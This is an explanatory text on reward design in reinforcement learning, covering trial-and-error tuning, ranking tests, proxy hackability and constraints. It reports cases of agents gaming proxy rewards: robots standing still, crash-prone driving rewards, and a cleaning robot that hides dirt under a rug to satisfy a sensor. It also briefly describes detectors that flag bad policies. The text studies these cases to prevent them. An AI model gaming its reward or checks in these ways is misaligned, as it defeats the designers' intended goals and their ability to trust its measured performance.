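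The researchers also tried to detect the bad policies without measuring the intended objective. Their three detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged large differences. The best detector for each task ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

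## Testing a shaped reward and deciding what to change

A designer can test a shaped reward without training an agent by writing down a few behaviours, working out what each would earn, and checking that the best behaviour earns the most. Most designers instead train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward's weights and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked research teams how they had arrived at their driving rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error.

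### What trial and error misses

Booth and colleagues studied this process in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

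When thirty experts each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the intended one. They tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, while the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer ranks situations in a seemingly sensible order, giving 1 for being fed, 0.7 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. If food and water are six steps apart, an agent that walks back and forth to eat and drink averages about 0.57 per step, less than the 0.64 it would average by staying at the water and never eating.

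The other common fault was overfitting, which 68% of the experts did. Their rewards worked with the algorithm and settings they had chosen but did worse than other rewards under different ones. Booth and colleagues also compared thousands of rewards by computer and found that changing the discount, the learning rate or the algorithm produced largely uncorrelated rankings. A designer who changes one of these should therefore test the reward again.

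### Ranking behaviours by hand

Knox and colleagues tested nine published rewards for self-driving cars by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

Their second test asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

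10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. This reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one of them was for a racing game. A much larger crash penalty would correct the risk level, but it could also teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

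The same ranking test works for the walking robot. The table uses the Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 m/s, γ = 0.99 and an effort penalty of 0.3 per step for any kind of walking:

| Behaviour, best first | Return, command 0.25 m/s | Return, command 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Walks properly | 70 | 70 |
| Walks but drags a leg | 70 | 70 |
| Stands still | 78 | 1.8 |
| Falls on the first step | 0.8 | 0.02 |

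At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the only fault is that the reward doesn't penalize dragging a leg. At 0.25 m/s, standing still also earns more reward than walking. A designer who tested only the faster command would miss the second fault.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

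(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q counts those they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete reversal. The walking reward scores 0.91 at 1 m/s (P = 5, Q = 0, X = 1) but 0.18 at 0.25 m/s (P = 3, Q = 2, X = 1). Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the behaviours start from the same states and continue indefinitely.

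Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning used the score to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the formulas. The score came from a ranking of 12 recorded behaviours, and the study didn't count the time needed to make the ranking.

Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 people to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the alignment score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The standard error reported for the group of five is also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every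 time and the others' almost never did. The result is encouraging, but one more successful reward in that group would have changed it considerably. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

A ranking covers only the behaviours that someone thought to include, so the list should contain some absurd ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested such behaviours on the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a collection of simulated humanoid tasks. Hand-scripted hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place earned about as much of the benchmark's own reward as the best learned policies. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of that reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. The scripted results show that the reward itself permits such behaviour, so the learned policies' unnatural movement wasn't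 just an oddity of training.

### Solving a small version exactly

If an agent trained on a plausible reward still misbehaves, the designer needs to know whether the policy that maximizes the reward is wrong or the agent failed to find it. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example in which the two problems look identical.

The agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and should reach a goal worth 10 in the opposite corner. Every other step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. Two pits also end the episode. They normally have a reward of −10, but Jueng raised it to 5 and then to 20. The nearest pit is four steps away and the goal is eight, so with a pit reward of R the returns are

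pit: 0.95³·R − 0.1·(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

goal: 0.95⁷·10 − 0.1·(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

The pit becomes the better choice when R exceeds 7.774. Jueng trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward and also computed the best policy exactly by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing:

| Pit reward | Return for the pit | Return for the goal | Best policy | Learned policy |
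|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, all 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, all 10 runs |

With a pit reward of 5, the agents failed to learn because they kept falling into the nearby pit, which ended the episode before they could find the goal. Better exploration might help, though Jueng didn't test this. With a pit reward of 20, better exploration would only lead them to the pit sooner. Jueng at first mistook the failure at 5 for reward hacking.

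Nobody can solve a full robot simulation this way, so a designer has to compare the returns of the learned and intended behaviours instead. Even if the intended behaviour earns more, the reward may still be wrong, because a third behaviour could earn more than both. Starting training from a policy that already behaves as intended can reveal a third behaviour like this. If the policy drifts away from the intended behaviour and its return rises, the reward favours something else. If its return falls, as it did for the two-propeller drone, the problem is in the learning.

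A simplified model helps only if it keeps the feature that causes the fault. If a designer models the walking robot's effort penalty as rising by 0.3 per m/s, the best speed for a command of 0.25 m/s is 0.21 m/s, and the reward looks nearly right. But this model omits the fixed penalty for walking at any speed, and that penalty is what makes standing still the best policy.

### Measuring the outcome during training

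A training run should record the intended outcome separately from the reward. For the walking robot, this could be the speed error in m/s, the number of falls and the distance covered. But a badly chosen measurement can be as misleading as the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes several such cases involving the humanoid that crept forward when told to stand.

When Bora was training a policy to lift a foot, the recorded foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target, but the policy never lifted the foot without exploration noise. The noise was about 40° at the ankles, enough to tip the foot onto its toe and raise its centre of mass while it still carried 360 newtons. More data wouldn't have corrected the figure, because every sample included the noise. Bora recommends testing the policy without noise and counting the height only while the foot presses on the ground with less than 1 newton.

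Averages hid another failure. The training used a *curriculum gate*, a rule that makes the task harder once the agent meets a standard. The gate required the mean error over ten joints and the whole movement to stay below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, but only for about 30% of the movement. Its contribution to the mean was therefore

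1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians

The recorded mean was 0.06 to 0.07, so the failure passed the gate. One joint could have missed its target by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, and still passed if the other joints had been perfect. A rule against falling didn't catch the failure either, because the robot kept both feet on the ground and didn't fall.

The gate raised the difficulty seven times, about as fast as its time limit allowed, and never blocked an increase. A gate that always opens gives no information about the agent's skill, so Bora suggests recording blocked increases and treating a curriculum without any as untested. He also replaced the mean error with the largest error of any moving joint and added a check that the foot leaves the ground. The new standard must be achievable. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the reference movement at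 half size, it was in the air for only about 30%.

The timing of pushes can also distort a test. Bora restarted all the simulated robots together and pushed them at the same moment, so the push always hit them at the same point in their stride. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s appeared to knock over 88% of them, while a push of 2 m/s from the same side appeared to knock over only 50%. After he randomised the timing, the share of walking robots that fell, averaged over four directions, rose as expected with the strength of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2 m/s.

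Watching videos is useful but can't replace measurements. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. The paper's two raters also judged whether tasks were complete, and their judgements correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoids.

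### Why no useful proxy is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as *hackable* if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but does worse on the intended objective. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition.

A proxy reward can rank two policies wrongly even if it never reverses the order of individual behaviours. Suppose the walking robot's designer values proper walking at 10, walking with a dragged leg at 5 and falling at 0, while the proxy gives them 70, 70 and 0. A policy that walks properly 90% of the time and otherwise falls at once has a proxy return of 63 and an intended value of 9. A policy that always drags a leg has a proxy return of 70 and an intended value of 5, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

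If an agent can mix its behaviours freely, it can hack a proxy whenever three behaviours don't lie on a straight line in a plot of intended value against proxy return. The mixtures of those three fill a triangle, and from any point inside it the agent can move slightly towards more proxy return and less intended value. A proxy is therefore unhackable only if its return is a rescaled version of the intended value, or if one of the two is the same for every behaviour.

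This result is too strict to serve as a pass-or-fail test. It proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never lead from the better one to the worse. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker requirement, which *Beyond Reward Hacking* summarises as a correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, such as the designer's starting policy. A designer can measure that correlation, but it gives little information about behaviours that the base policy rarely shows. It can also weaken during training, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so the designer should measure it again on the trained agent.

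### Matching the change to the fault

The tests narrow down what to change:

| Finding | Change to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The intended behaviour earns most, but early attempts earn nearly equal rewards | A wider kernel, a heavier tail or an added wide term | Poor tracking earns more |
| The intended behaviour earns most, but the agent needs guidance towards it | A potential | A misleading potential slows learning |
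| The agent settles slightly off target | A narrower kernel or a pointed one | Weak signal far away, or jerky movement |
| The agent earns a term's reward without making progress | Remove the term or measure something else | Learning may stall without it |
| A penalty makes the agent give up the task | A limit in place of the penalty | No incentive to do better than the limit |

Knox and colleagues accept tuning shaping terms by trial and error if the task reward stays separate and fixed. They also accept changing the task reward after seeing behaviour that reveals a mistake in how that reward measures success. They recommend reporting the return both with and without shaping. None of the eight papers using shaping that they examined closely described which part of the reward was shaping and which was the task.

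### Limits in place of penalties

Under a penalty, the agent may accept more of something undesirable if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A constraint instead limits the undesirable quantity and doesn't change the reward while the agent stays within that limit. If the designer replaces the walking robot's effort penalty with a limit of 0.3 on average effort, walking earns a reward of 1 per step and becomes the best policy even at a command of 0.25 m/s. The robot then has no reason to use less effort than the limit allows, unless a small penalty remains.

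Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six quadrupeds and one humanoid with three reward terms and 11 constraints. Some constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range. Others limit an average, such as how fast the feet slip. The algorithm maximises

J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t

where J is the expected return, Cₖ is the expected discounted cost for constraint k, dₖ is its limit and t is a constant. The logarithm falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit. With t = 100, its slope is only 0.01 when the margin dₖ − Cₖ is 1, but it reaches 1 when the margin is 0.01. An untrained robot breaks many limits, which would make the logarithm undefined, so the program temporarily loosens each broken limit to just above the current cost.

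The robots weighed between 11 and 135 kg, and the team changed only one reward coefficient from robot to robot, the one for torque. The team also had to adapt several limits to each robot's size and shape, but limits in metres or degrees are easier to choose than reward coefficients.

The team also compared the effort of tuning. They started with a robot that moved forward but hit the ground with its body, slipped, and didn't trot. With weights alone, they needed nine rounds of training and adjustment to correct all three problems. With constraints they needed three:

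| Method | Rounds | Velocity reward | Foot slip | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weights | 9 | 0.87 | 0.12 m/s | 3% |
| Constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% |

The number of rounds comes from one worked example, not a measured average, and it depends on the starting guesses. The first penalty weight was 1 and the one that worked was 10,000, so an engineer with a better first guess would have needed fewer rounds. The same team chose both the weights and the limits.

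Predicting the costs of ten constraints with one shared network added only about 10% to the computation time, compared with 25% for separate networks. Training still took about 24 hours for a controller with full information from the simulator and 8 hours for a second that used only the robot's own sensors.

The constant t must be chosen carefully, because both low and high values caused problems. At 10, the robots stayed far inside the limits but tracked their commands less well. At 1,000, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Even when a constraint is satisfied, the behavior it limits can still occur at some steps. The limit on body contact was 2.5% of steps, which at 100 steps per second allows two or three contacts every second. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real robot's joint angles left their permitted range in 0.7% of readings. A limit that must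 never be broken, such as one that protects a person, needs a separate safety mechanism.

### A robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a remedy for a reward that measures the wrong thing. A cleaning robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. The true reward counts units of dirt delivered to the bin.

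Before training, Osei compared two scripted robots on 20 random layouts. The robot that covered dirt ended with a sensor count of 24.0, the maximum, and the one that delivered it ended with 23.9. This ranking test exposed the fault immediately, because hiding dirt and cleaning it up produced almost the same count. Covering is also faster, so it earns a higher discounted return.

Osei then trained one agent on the proxy and another with an added cost of 1 for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. The second agent lost 2 points of reward for each unit of cost:

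| | Proxy only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The remedy stopped the agent from covering dirt, but half of the dirt still didn't reach the bin. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards the first agent's. The penalty alone was therefore probably not enough, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the demonstrations. Both agents trained on a single layout.

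Although Osei calls the method constrained, it uses an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. Its effect follows from an identity that Osei proves for this grid:

proxy total = true total + cost total

Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds 1 to the proxy, and the robot has either delivered it, which adds 1 to the true total, or hidden or kept it, which adds 1 to the cost. Subtracting twice the cost, and leaving aside discounting and the potential-based shaping that Osei also used, gives a training reward of

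true total − cost total

so delivering a unit earns 1 and hiding it loses 1. Any weight above 1 would make hiding unprofitable.

The published figures don't fully match this account. The second agent's cost total was 1, so it must have ended the episode with dirt it hadn't delivered, although according to the text it abandoned none. The first agent's sensor count rose from 20 to 23, but its reported proxy total is 2.

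Osei also derives a guarantee for a version with a hard limit. If the cost can't exceed K, the true total is at least the proxy total minus K. With K = 0, every unit that disappears from view must have reached the bin. A robot that does nothing also satisfies that limit, so the proxy still has to provide the incentive to clean.

The penalty depends on detecting every way of hiding dirt. By the same identity, a designer who can do that can subtract the penalty from the proxy to get the true reward. The penalty is most useful against a particular exploit that the designer knows about and can detect, and it offers no protection against exploits nobody has noticed.
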